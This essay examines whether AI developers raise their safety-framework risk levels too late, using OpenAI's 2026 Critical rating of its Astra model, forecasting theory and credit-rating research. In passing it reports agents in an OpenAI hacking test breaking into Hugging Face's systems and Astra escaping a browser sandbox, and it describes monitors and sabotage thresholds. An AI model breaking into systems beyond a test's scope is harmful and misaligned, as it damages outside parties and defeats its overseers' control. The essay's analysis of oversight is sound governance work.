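# Do AI developers raise their risk levels too late? Capability thresholds, reluctant escalation and its costs

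## How AI developers sort models into risk levels

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer names the model abilities it considers dangerous and commits to safeguards for models that have them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The policies sort models, or the dangers models pose, into risk levels. At a higher level, the developer must have more safeguards in place before it releases a model, and in some cases before it continues developing it. The developer wrote the rules, runs most of the tests and chooses the level, so it largely decides when to raise a rating.

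OpenAI had to make such a choice in August 2026. Over a few days, its staff tested Astra, a model still in development, and saw large gains in hacking skill. OpenAI's highest risk level, Critical, covers a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. The early results did not settle whether Astra could do that. More testing might have settled it, whereas a Critical rating would immediately delay work and add expense, because OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models even during training. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model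 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

### The if-then design

METR introduced the idea behind these policies in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September. Anthropic dates version 1.0 of its policy to 19 September, and OpenAI published its own in December. Under these policies, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place. The dangerous ability is called the capability threshold, and the developer describes it in words, for example "can help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon". Tests provide evidence of whether a model has reached it. The protections may include training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, and securing its weights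 (the files that contain the trained model) against theft. Many of the policies also commit the developer to halt development if a model gains the ability before the protections are in place.

An advantage of the design is that a developer can agree to it early, before a particular product and its launch date are at stake. Its weakness is in the testing, because a threshold describes something that might happen in the world, such as a novice building a weapon, and developers won't stage that as a test. Testers instead measure something narrower, such as how well a model answers questions about laboratory problems, and people then have to judge what the score means. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, scores that suggest a model may have reached the real threshold, but it bases the finding itself on what it calls holistic judgment of all the evidence. Because the finding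 depends on judgment, a developer can make it sooner or later.

### OpenAI: High and Critical

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the research behind better models. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical carries a meaningful risk of opening a new kind of route to such harm, with no ready precedent. In biology, the difference is roughly between helping a novice make a known threat and helping an expert invent a highly dangerous new one.

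The High level mainly restricts release. OpenAI may not deploy a model at this level until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It must also have security controls during development and, only for models that reach High in cybersecurity, protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. It also promised to halt further development until it had specified what would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's reading of the 2025 text, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

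The evidence goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. It makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision. It is now less clear who prepares the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

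OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 without having done so. It had promised on 18 August to "evolve" the framework, and on 28 September, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on one that would codify its new training practices. The company's public announcements show no successor to the 2025 version by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the safeguards it uses in research, internal deployment and public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements and leaves the older framework in use. The announcement of Astra's rating, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), comes close to setting the standard that the framework lacks for safeguards at Critical.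 It says they must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking hardened systems with the model, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own.

### Anthropic: what remains of the AI Safety Levels

Anthropic built its original scheme on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a numbered ladder in which each rung stood for a set of security and deployment safeguards. The third edition of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced most of the ladder with a duty to argue. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, there are four thresholds:

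- significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, for people with basic training
- the ability to stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop novel weapons of this kind
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later
- automation, or dramatic acceleration, of the work of top research teams, with AI research itself as the case Anthropic tests for

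For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic's own plans keep one of its earlier safety levels, ASL-3. It promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections" against weapons misuse, which include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), bounties for outsiders who find ways around them, and security controls. For novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses.

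For the other two thresholds, Anthropic's own plan consists largely of monitoring, security projects, tests of the model's behaviour and disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risk from its models together. It must also produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In other circumstances, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

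The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The decision needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

None of the four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, so this policy has no cyber level for an Anthropic model with Astra's results to reach. The model's hacking skill could still matter to the assessment of sabotage.

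### Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) defines a CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. This version also added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover risks that Google calls significant rather than severe.

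Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. If the model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before release and support that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient. It must also secure the weights, though it may judge its existing security adequate if it matches what other developers apply to similar models. A misuse CCL requires no deployment safeguards for internal use or further training. A CCL for machine-learning research requires them for high-risk internal use as well as external release, but not for further development.

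Google's and OpenAI's schemes differ on a case like Astra. If Astra had been Google's model and had reached the cyber CCL, Google could have kept training it and using it in-house, provided the weights were adequately secured. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, applies to the training itself. For low-risk deployments, such as to a few trusted testers, what Google calls "the appropriate governance function" may skip the assessment if it would accept the risk even from a model at a critical level.

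### Below the threshold, above it, or unable to tell

Showing that a model is above a threshold takes different evidence from showing that it is below. A demonstration is strong evidence that a model is above. By 1 September Astra had built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox, which is meant to contain hostile code, and ran commands on the host computer. It had also found flaws in a hardened operating system and combined them to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded from this and other evidence that the model met the Critical threshold.

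A rule-out is an argument that a model has not reached a threshold. It has to rest on the model's failure at a task that testers tried hard to get it to do. Such arguments are fragile because the model might have succeeded with better tools, better prompts or more computing power. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

When a rule-out fails, the developer learns that its evidence no longer supports the lower risk level, but it learns less about whether the model has reached the higher one. On 7 August OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was below Critical, but it did not yet know that Astra had reached that level. A developer in that position can keep the lower level until it has proof, or it can make a precautionary designation, applying the higher level's safeguards while it continues testing. OpenAI took the precautionary course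 for Astra's development, and 25 days later a positive finding confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. Given the evidence on 7 August, the decision would have been just as reasonable if the later tests had come out the other way, and the pause would have delayed the work just as much.

The frameworks treat this middle state differently. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, and it requires extra safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. Google uses alert thresholds, based on test results and expert assessments, to give warning before a model reaches a CCL. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google has to assess how close the CCL is and draw up a response, but the response may be to move the alert threshold if Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL. Anthropic requires stronger evidence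 for its automated research threshold than for its sabotage threshold. The sabotage threshold applies once such sabotage is "plausible". The research threshold applies only if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that the pace of AI progress has doubled or will double, plausibly in large part because of automation.

### Three delays

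The declaration lag is the time between a model gaining a capability and its developer declaring the matching risk level. For Astra, the lag ended on 7 August if the precautionary step counts as a declaration, or on 1 September if only the positive finding does. The start is harder to date because Astra may have had the capability for some time before anyone tested for it, and neither announcement gives a date for when it gained it.

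Declaring a higher risk level protects nobody until the safeguards work, and getting them to work takes time. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records Astra's release on 3 September. The safeguards took about three and a half weeks from 7 August to reach the standard OpenAI wanted for release. OpenAI declared them sufficient in the same post as the positive finding, so there was no wait after that finding. A precautionary designation is meant to provide this head start. Some of the work had begun before 7 August, after agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

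The public may also learn of a finding well after the company does. For Astra the gap was one night, but OpenAI's framework did not require that speed because it ties publication to major deployments. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish after it determines that a model in internal use is significantly riskier. A developer could therefore take months to make that determination and still meet the deadline by publishing a week later. The tests that OpenAI and Google require before a public release force them to make a decision. The timing is looser for a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI chooses "an appropriate checkpoint", and Google runs its process "as appropriate" during development.

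## How to tell a late rating from a rising risk

A developer that has raised its risk ratings several times and never lowered one may have been slow to raise them. But a prompt developer would leave the same record, because new models really are more capable than the ones before them and accurate ratings have to rise with them. The difference is that an observer could have predicted the slow developer's changes, on average, from what that developer already knew.

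### The martingale test

To apply this idea, an observer needs a claim that stays fixed while the evidence changes. An example is "this model, with the tools available today, can help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon". The claim is already true or false, and only the developer's knowledge can change. If the developer puts a probability on it, today's figure should equal the expected value of tomorrow's, which is the average of all the figures it might state tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

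P(today) = E[P(tomorrow)]

Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates a martingale when the expected next value equals the current one. A developer's risk estimates should have this property, because a developer who expects the next round of evidence to raise its estimate, on balance, already has grounds to raise it now. Economists who study forecasting, following William Nordhaus, call forecasts efficient when earlier revisions don't help predict the next one.

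Suppose a developer announces a 5% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, with more tests due next month. Its staff think there is an 80% chance that they will then raise the figure to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will cut it to 2%. The average they expect is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%, so by their own expectations they should have announced 8.4%. If 10% and 2% were the only possible results, 5% would make sense only if the chance of an increase were 37.5%.

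The rule applies to the average of the possible later estimates, so a rise can still be more likely than a fall. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith imagines a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there is none, the boat will pass a "no waterfall" sign after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death is now 8%. There is an 80% chance that the boat will pass the one-mile point without a sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance that the sign will be there, which would lower it to zero. The passenger can expect to become more worried and still be right to say 8% today. A developer may be in the same position while it waits for a test that probably won't clear its model but would be very reassuring if it did.

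Carlsmith points out that nobody should see more than a 1 in x chance that their probability of a bad outcome will grow x-fold. If the chance of doubling were above one half, the average expected future probability would exceed today's, even if the probability fell to zero in every other case. The developer in the example saw an 80% chance of doubling, so its 5% estimate fails this check.

Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to one of his own estimates. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together those figures implied that he would put the danger at about 8% once such systems existed. He could see the mistake without new evidence about AI, because he expected to be much more frightened than that by then. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

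People break the rule in both directions. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a statistical test that works even when nobody knows what the right beliefs were. The test adds up the squares of the changes in a forecaster's probability and compares the total with the fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability p is p(1 − p). For someone who updates correctly, the two are equal on average. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% too much movement, which is the opposite of a late rater's error.

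*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI developers behave the same way, they are most likely to raise their risk levels late when a test result is dramatic, and may overreact to minor results.

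### Newer models and slipping dates

The claim "our newest model has crossed the threshold" refers to a different model after each release, so its probability can rise predictably without anyone having made a mistake. In January a developer might estimate a 3% chance that its current model has crossed the threshold, a 10% chance for the model due in summer and a 30% chance for the one due in winter. If it gives those same figures as each model arrives, the risk from its newest model will have grown tenfold in a year, as predicted, and none of its ratings will have been late.

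The martingale rule does apply to each of those forecasts separately. "The model we release next winter will have crossed the threshold" is a fixed claim, so the 30% probability assigned to it should not drift in a foreseeable direction between January and the release. If the developer were raising its ratings late, it would regularly give models a higher probability on arrival than it had forecast, and observers would learn to expect the gap.

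The rule also applies to forecasts of when the crossing will happen. Suppose a developer's average estimate for the crossing is 1 December, but it sees a 70% chance that its next review will move the date two months earlier and a 30% chance that the review will move it one month later. On average the date will move 1.1 months earlier, so the estimate should already be late October. One large revision may just reflect surprising news. But if the date moves earlier at review after review, and outsiders could profitably have bet on each move, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. If anything, quiet months should push the date slightly later, because each one rules out an early crossing.

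A chart of risk levels can look the same whether the risk is growing or the forecaster is slow. A chart of forecast dates can show the difference, but developers publish those dates far less readily than risk levels.

### When to escalate

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't tell a developer when to act, since that depends on the cost of being wrong. Let C be the cost of a false alarm, meaning the expense and delay of applying a higher level's safeguards to a model that hasn't crossed the threshold. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the expected harm from treating a model as safe when it has crossed. If p is the probability that it has crossed, escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and holding back has an expected cost of pM. Escalation becomes the cheaper choice when pM is at least (1 − p)C, which is when

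p ≥ C / (C + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should escalate once the probability that a model has crossed the threshold reaches 1/21, or about 4.8%. Waiting until the probability reaches 50% makes sense only if the two mistakes are equally bad. A developer that insists on being 95% sure is acting as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss.

How much harm waiting does depends on how fast the probability rises. Suppose the odds that a developer's newest model has crossed the capability threshold double every two months. (The example uses a succession of models because steady doubling for a single unchanging model would break the martingale rule.) At 4.8%, the odds are 1 to 20. Reaching even odds takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3, doublings, which is about 8.6 months.

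| Cost of a miss, in false alarms (M/C) | Escalate at | Delay from waiting for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | none |
| 5 | 16.7% | 4.6 months |
| 20 | 4.8% | 8.6 months |
| 100 | 1.0% | 13.3 months |

A developer that counts only its own losses will use a smaller M than the public would. If it sets the ratio at 5 when the true figure is 20, it will escalate four months late by this calculation, even if its probabilities are correct.

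The formula simplifies the choice in ways that can favour either escalating or waiting. It treats the decision as final, but a developer expecting a decisive test result next week might reasonably wait a week. It also assumes that the higher level's safeguards would prevent all the harm. If they would prevent only half, M should be half as large. C shrinks if a developer has already built most of the safeguards, which lowers the escalation point.

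Under the formula, a developer that escalates as soon as the probability reaches 4.8% will find that about 20 out of 21 escalations were unnecessary, even though each was the right decision at the time. That share would be lower if evidence arrived in large jumps, since the probability for a model could go from 2% to 40% overnight. Even so, when escalating too late is so much worse than escalating unnecessarily, a long record of escalations that all turned out to be justified would suggest that the developer had been waiting for far more certainty than it needed.

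Outsiders can't see most of this from risk levels. In the doubling example, the probability for the newest model goes from 4.8% to 9.1% after two months, then to 16.7%, 28.6% and 44.4%. A developer that raises its rating at 50% would report the same level until the ninth month and then announce a step up, so the risk would look flat and then seem to jump. The developer could make the same announcement after a real surprise, such as a new model doing far better than anyone expected in its first week of testing. Readers can't tell these histories apart from a rating with two or three levels. They also can't run the martingale test on the rating directly, because a level is not a probability.

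### Downgrades that follow downgrades

Corporate credit ratings are the best-measured parallel to AI risk levels. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to CCC, with D for default. Like the people who set AI risk levels, their analysts use judgment to sort a continuous quantity into a few steps. Unlike AI, credit rating has decades of exactly dated ratings for thousands of companies, and the outcome, default, is easy to recognise.

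In the simplest statistical model of ratings, a company's chance of being downgraded depends only on its present grade. Lando and Skødeberg (2002), in *Analyzing rating transitions and rating drift with continuous observations*, tested this on Standard & Poor's ratings of 6,659 firms from 1981 to 1997. They compared firms in the same grade by whether their last rating change had been up or down. In most grades, firms that had arrived by a downgrade were significantly more likely to be downgraded again, and in several grades about three times as likely. Previous upgrades had little effect on the chance of further upgrades. The pattern was weaker among financial firms.

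Lando and Skødeberg's method matters for AI as much as their result. Some earlier researchers had looked at firms after a downgrade and counted whether the next change was down or up. Lando and Skødeberg objected that a firm with a high grade has more room to fall than to rise, so further downgrades would outnumber upgrades there even if the agencies acted promptly. Counting consecutive increases in AI risk levels has the same flaw, because models improve and the next change is likely to be upward even if developers act promptly. A sound test compares cases that reached the same level by different routes, and AI has hardly any of those.

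Güttler and Raupach (2008), in *The impact of downward rating momentum on credit portfolio risk*, found the same drift in a later sample of 11,230 companies rated by Standard & Poor's between 1996 and 2005. Among companies rated CCC, 47.2% of those that had just been downgraded to that grade defaulted within a year, compared with 19.9% of the others. They estimated that if an investor ignored this drift, their figure for the loss that a bond portfolio has only a 0.1% chance of exceeding would be too low by 3.5% on average and by at least 8.1% one time in twenty. Those errors are modest, but the researchers thought them large enough to leave some banks with too little capital. *Capturing Model Risk and Rating Momentum in the Estimation of Probabilities* (2018) adds that drift makes defaults among investment-grade bonds more likely than the simple model implies.

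Drift could mean that agencies are slow to take in news, or that they take it in but hold back from changing ratings. Löffler (2002), in *Avoiding the rating bounce*, used a simulation to show how much holding back could explain. He let each simulated borrower's credit quality wander at random, so past changes didn't help predict future ones, and sorted it into 17 grades. He then counted pairs of successive rating changes and divided the number in the same direction by the number in opposite directions. When the simulated agency changed ratings as soon as a borrower crossed a boundary, the ratio was 0.39, so coarse grades alone don't produce drift. Reversals were more common because a borrower that has just crossed a boundary is usually only slightly past it and can easily slip back.

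Löffler next had the agency suppress any change that was too likely to be reversed. The ratio rose to between 0.98 and 4.01, depending on how strict the rule was. For comparison, he cites Edward Altman and Duen-Li Kao's figures for real bonds issued from 1970 to 1985, which average 1.75. Rating changes also came later. His borrowers began with a 0.94% chance of defaulting within a year. By the month before their first downgrade, the median chance was 1.04% without the rule and as high as 2.41% under the strictest version. At one intermediate setting, where the agency tolerated a 20% chance of reversal within a year, a borrower's credit quality had to move almost a full grade past the boundary before its rating changed.

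He also checked whether infrequent reviews could explain the pattern. An agency that reviewed its ratings only every six months, but set them accurately each time, still produced more reversals than repeats, with a ratio of 0.80. Its ratings were also more timely than those of an agency that monitored every month but avoided reversals at one of the rule's intermediate settings. An AI developer that dislikes reversing its ratings could become late in the same way, even if it tests its models often and has no wish to hide anything.

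Downward drift also seems to be absent from ratings made without the agencies' habits, which is further evidence that it comes from those habits. Güttler and Raupach cite one study that found no downward drift in banks' internal ratings, and another that found none in a system based purely on scores. The samples differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the results are what one would expect if companies' fortunes were not the main cause.

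In a 2001 statement quoted by Löffler, Moody's defended its policy of changing a rating only when the change is "unlikely to be reversed within a relatively short period of time", saying that the market expects stable ratings. This defence has some merit, because a mistaken downgrade may help to cause the trouble it predicts. It can oblige funds to sell the company's bonds and can trigger restrictions in its loan agreements. After the energy company Enron defaulted, Moody's asked market participants about the quality and timeliness of its ratings, and their answers strengthened its support for the policy.

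Löffler replied that investors have different needs, and that even one who generally prefers stable ratings will sometimes need to know a borrower's true condition. He suggested that agencies disclose how far past a boundary a borrower must go before they change its rating, or replace grades with a continuous scale. His point applies quite well to AI. Engineers and customers benefit from risk levels that don't flip back and forth every month, especially when each change means adding or removing expensive safeguards. But developers can keep the level steady without keeping the underlying estimate private. Rating agencies publish outlooks alongside their ratings for roughly this reason.

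Rating agencies' incentives, like their policy, encourage slow rating changes. Löffler (2011), in *Can Market Discipline Work in the Case of Rating Agencies?*, found that Moody's own share price fell when the agency reversed a rating, the more visible mistake, but did not consistently react when a highly rated borrower defaulted. Most large agencies are also paid by the companies they rate. Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2013), in *An Empirical Analysis of Changes in the Relative Timeliness*, found that agencies paid by investors had tended to change their ratings first, but that their lead weakened after American regulatory reforms between 2002 and 2006. The timing suggests that outside pressure can make a rater quicker, though other things changed in those years too. An AI developer has a more direct interest in the result than any of these agencies because it is rating its own product.

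### Few ratings and no agreed date of crossing

Researchers studying credit ratings could detect drift because they had thousands of companies to compare. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when the total movement across all claims is at least 3. A claim that starts at 5% and is eventually settled as true or false contributes 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, on average, so an observer would need about 63 such claims. A developer that assessed six models a year against a single threshold would take more than ten years to supply that many, and it would have to publish a probability each time.

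A single history of ratings is almost useless for telling a late rating from a rising risk, even if every change in it goes the same way. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who starts a long campaign with even odds and will win unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without a gaffe raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, even a forecaster who made no mistakes will have raised her estimate every day for months. A developer could be in the same position if it kept looking for proof that a model was below a threshold and kept failing to find it.

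Forecast dates are even harder to judge. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so an observer has some idea of what counts as a large move. Dates have no such bounds, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of average forecasts, however erratic or one-sided, can be quite likely under some set of assumptions. To test a series of dates, an observer would also need to know the forecaster's range of uncertainty.

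The more serious gap is that someone who ignores evidence can pass the test. A person who never sees a signal, or disregards it, ends up with beliefs that look just like those of a careful person who had less information. A developer that skips an awkward experiment can therefore hold probabilities that pass the test and still raise its risk rating too late. Anyone who checks a developer's numbers for drift also has to check what it chose to measure.

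AI risk also has no equivalent of default. As with Astra, the date on which a model gained an ability is rarely on record. If testers return to an old model with better tools and it succeeds, they can argue that it had the ability all along. But the developer may fairly answer that the model could not have done it without the newer tools. Two observers who agree on every test result can therefore still date the crossing of the threshold months apart.

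Hindsight makes it harder to date when a model crossed a threshold. Once it clearly has, ambiguous results from six months earlier start to look like warnings. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay raises a related problem with the example of financial markets, where interest-rate forecasts have seemed to change predictably. The reader argues that such a pattern need not be irrational when people are learning about something that changes slowly. Someone looking back over the whole series can see a trend that nobody could have been sure of while it was forming.

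The best protection is to use only what the developer had in writing before it raised the rating. If the developer admitted that it could no longer firmly rule out the higher level for its current model, then kept the old rating for months, that is much better evidence of a predictable lag than a statement that it expected its next model to reach the higher level. Such a statement is a forecast of growth and concerns a different model.

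## What a developer gains and loses by declaring a higher level

A developer can estimate a risk correctly and still raise its rating late. It takes on the burden of a higher level as soon as it declares one, while other people would suffer most of the harm if it waited too long. But it can also profit from saying publicly that its model is dangerous, which gives it a reason to declare early.

### What declaring costs

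Many of the public figures come from the delay to Astra, although OpenAI links one part of it, a two-week pause in training, to the Hugging Face break-in rather than to the rating. How much revenue a delay costs depends on what rivals are selling at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A delay puts only part of that at risk, because older models keep bringing in revenue. But he links the quarter's disappointing growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with competitors'.

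Monitoring uses computing power that could otherwise serve customers or train models. At OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's reasoning and actions. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored, though OpenAI says this varies widely between kinds of work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this as "a fifth of the machine". If monitored use took up a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring would add 5% to the total.

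The Critical rating caused only part of that expense. OpenAI requires the same monitoring during training and tests with tools for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it rates only High. The finding of 7 August extended that requirement to the rest of Astra's work with tools. OpenAI later began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools as well, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

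Security work takes engineers' time as well. OpenAI now runs code written by its models in stronger sandboxes, keeps riskier work off the internet and has removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It reports "great cost and delays" to its research. It also applies the strictest controls to all its other cyber-related work, so concern about one model slowed other projects too.

Some of the losses fall on customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks and tasks unrelated to hacking. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and carry on, but a task sent by a customer's own software stops. OpenAI offered the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers first. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that this would prevent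 some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

A public rating attracts officials' attention. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical, it also promised to work with government agencies on testing the model. Anyone who later investigates or sues a developer can cite the date it acknowledged the danger. Most of these burdens carry over to later models, because a developer that gave an equally capable successor a lower rating would have to explain why.

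### The last step before the line

These costs matter more when they all come due at once. Suppose a higher level requires $100 million of safeguards as soon as a model crosses its threshold. The developer can improve the model up to the threshold without paying for any of them, but the next small improvement costs $100 million. Economists call this jump a notch, and taxpayers near a notch in an income tax tend to report incomes just below it.

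An AI developer can't easily keep a model's abilities just below a threshold, but it can stop testing for them. Suppose a $1 million test has a 30% chance of showing that the model has crossed the threshold, which would require $100 million of safeguards. The expected cost of running the test is $1 million + 0.3 × $100 million = $31 million, so a developer that considered only money would run it only if the answer were worth at least that much. If the safeguards came in ten steps of $10 million each, and a bad result triggered only the next step, the expected cost would be $4 million.

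Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company argued the old rules discouraged it from declaring higher thresholds, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. The admission is informative because it is unflattering, but it also helped Anthropic justify dropping its commitment to pause. It is evidence that the pressure existed, but it doesn't show that any rating was wrong.

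A sharp line also has advantages. Williams and Freund, writing for the research group GovAI, argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have encouraged other companies and governments to act. A long series of small steps would be a weaker signal and would give the developer more boundaries to argue about.

### The developer's own escalation point

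The escalation formula, p ≥ C / (C + M), uses the full cost to society of a false alarm (C) and of a miss (M). A developer that looks after its own interests will count only its share of each. If it bears a fraction a of the false-alarm cost and a fraction b of the cost of a miss, it escalates when

p ≥ aC / (aC + bM)

Suppose again that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Society would want the developer to escalate once the probability reaches 4.8%. A developer that bears the whole loss from a false alarm but only a tenth of the loss from a miss sees a miss as only twice as bad, so it waits until the probability reaches 33%. If the odds double every two months, as in the earlier example, it escalates 6.6 months late. That delay depends only on the ratio of a to b. It would still be 6.6 months if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, although both escalation points would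 be lower.

| Share of false-alarm cost borne | Share of miss cost borne | Developer escalates at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4.8% | none |
| 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 2.0 months |
| 50% | 10% | 20.0% | 4.6 months |
| 100% | 10% | 33.3% | 6.6 months |
| 100% | 1% | 83.3% | 13.3 months |

The formula understates how sure a developer would need to be before escalating, because it counts the expense of safeguards only when the alarm is false, and a developer pays for them either way. Counting them in both cases changes the condition to p ≥ aC / bM. Society's escalation point barely moves, from 4.8% to 5%, while the developer's rises from 33% to 50%. A developer that bore less than a twentieth of the loss from a miss would not escalate even if it were certain that its model had crossed the threshold, unless a law or its own promise obliged it to.

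Nobody has measured these shares, and the one-tenth figure is only an illustration. The calculation also assumes that the developer bears all the losses from a false alarm, which is probably too much. Some fall on blocked customers and on people whose software stays vulnerable because a defender could not use the model. If the developer bears half the losses, its escalation point falls to 20%.

If a developer fails to declare a level its model has reached, the fraction of the resulting harm it bears depends first on what courts could make it pay. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so the developer bears a smaller fraction of the harm as the harm grows. A company that could lose at most $200 billion would bear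 a fifth of a $1 trillion disaster, even if a court held it wholly responsible. Victims would also have to trace the damage to a particular model, which may be hard after a cyberattack.

Insurance could correct some of this if premiums rose whenever a developer delayed declaring a higher risk level. But *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be able to cover a catastrophic incident. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company wrote little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. His complaint fits the idea that private and public costs differ, but doesn't show by how much.

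Reputation raises the developer's share, but only for misses that outsiders discover. A company blamed for a disaster may lose far more in business than a court would award. The people who run these companies would also suffer in a catastrophe. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. A founder with that fear has a strong personal reason to avoid a miss, but may fear a rival's model even more and conclude that slowing down while others continue would make things worse.

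Anthropic's legal form pushes in the same direction. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz doubts how much protection this gives, because he thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body rather than an AI safety body, and that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

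### When danger is good for business

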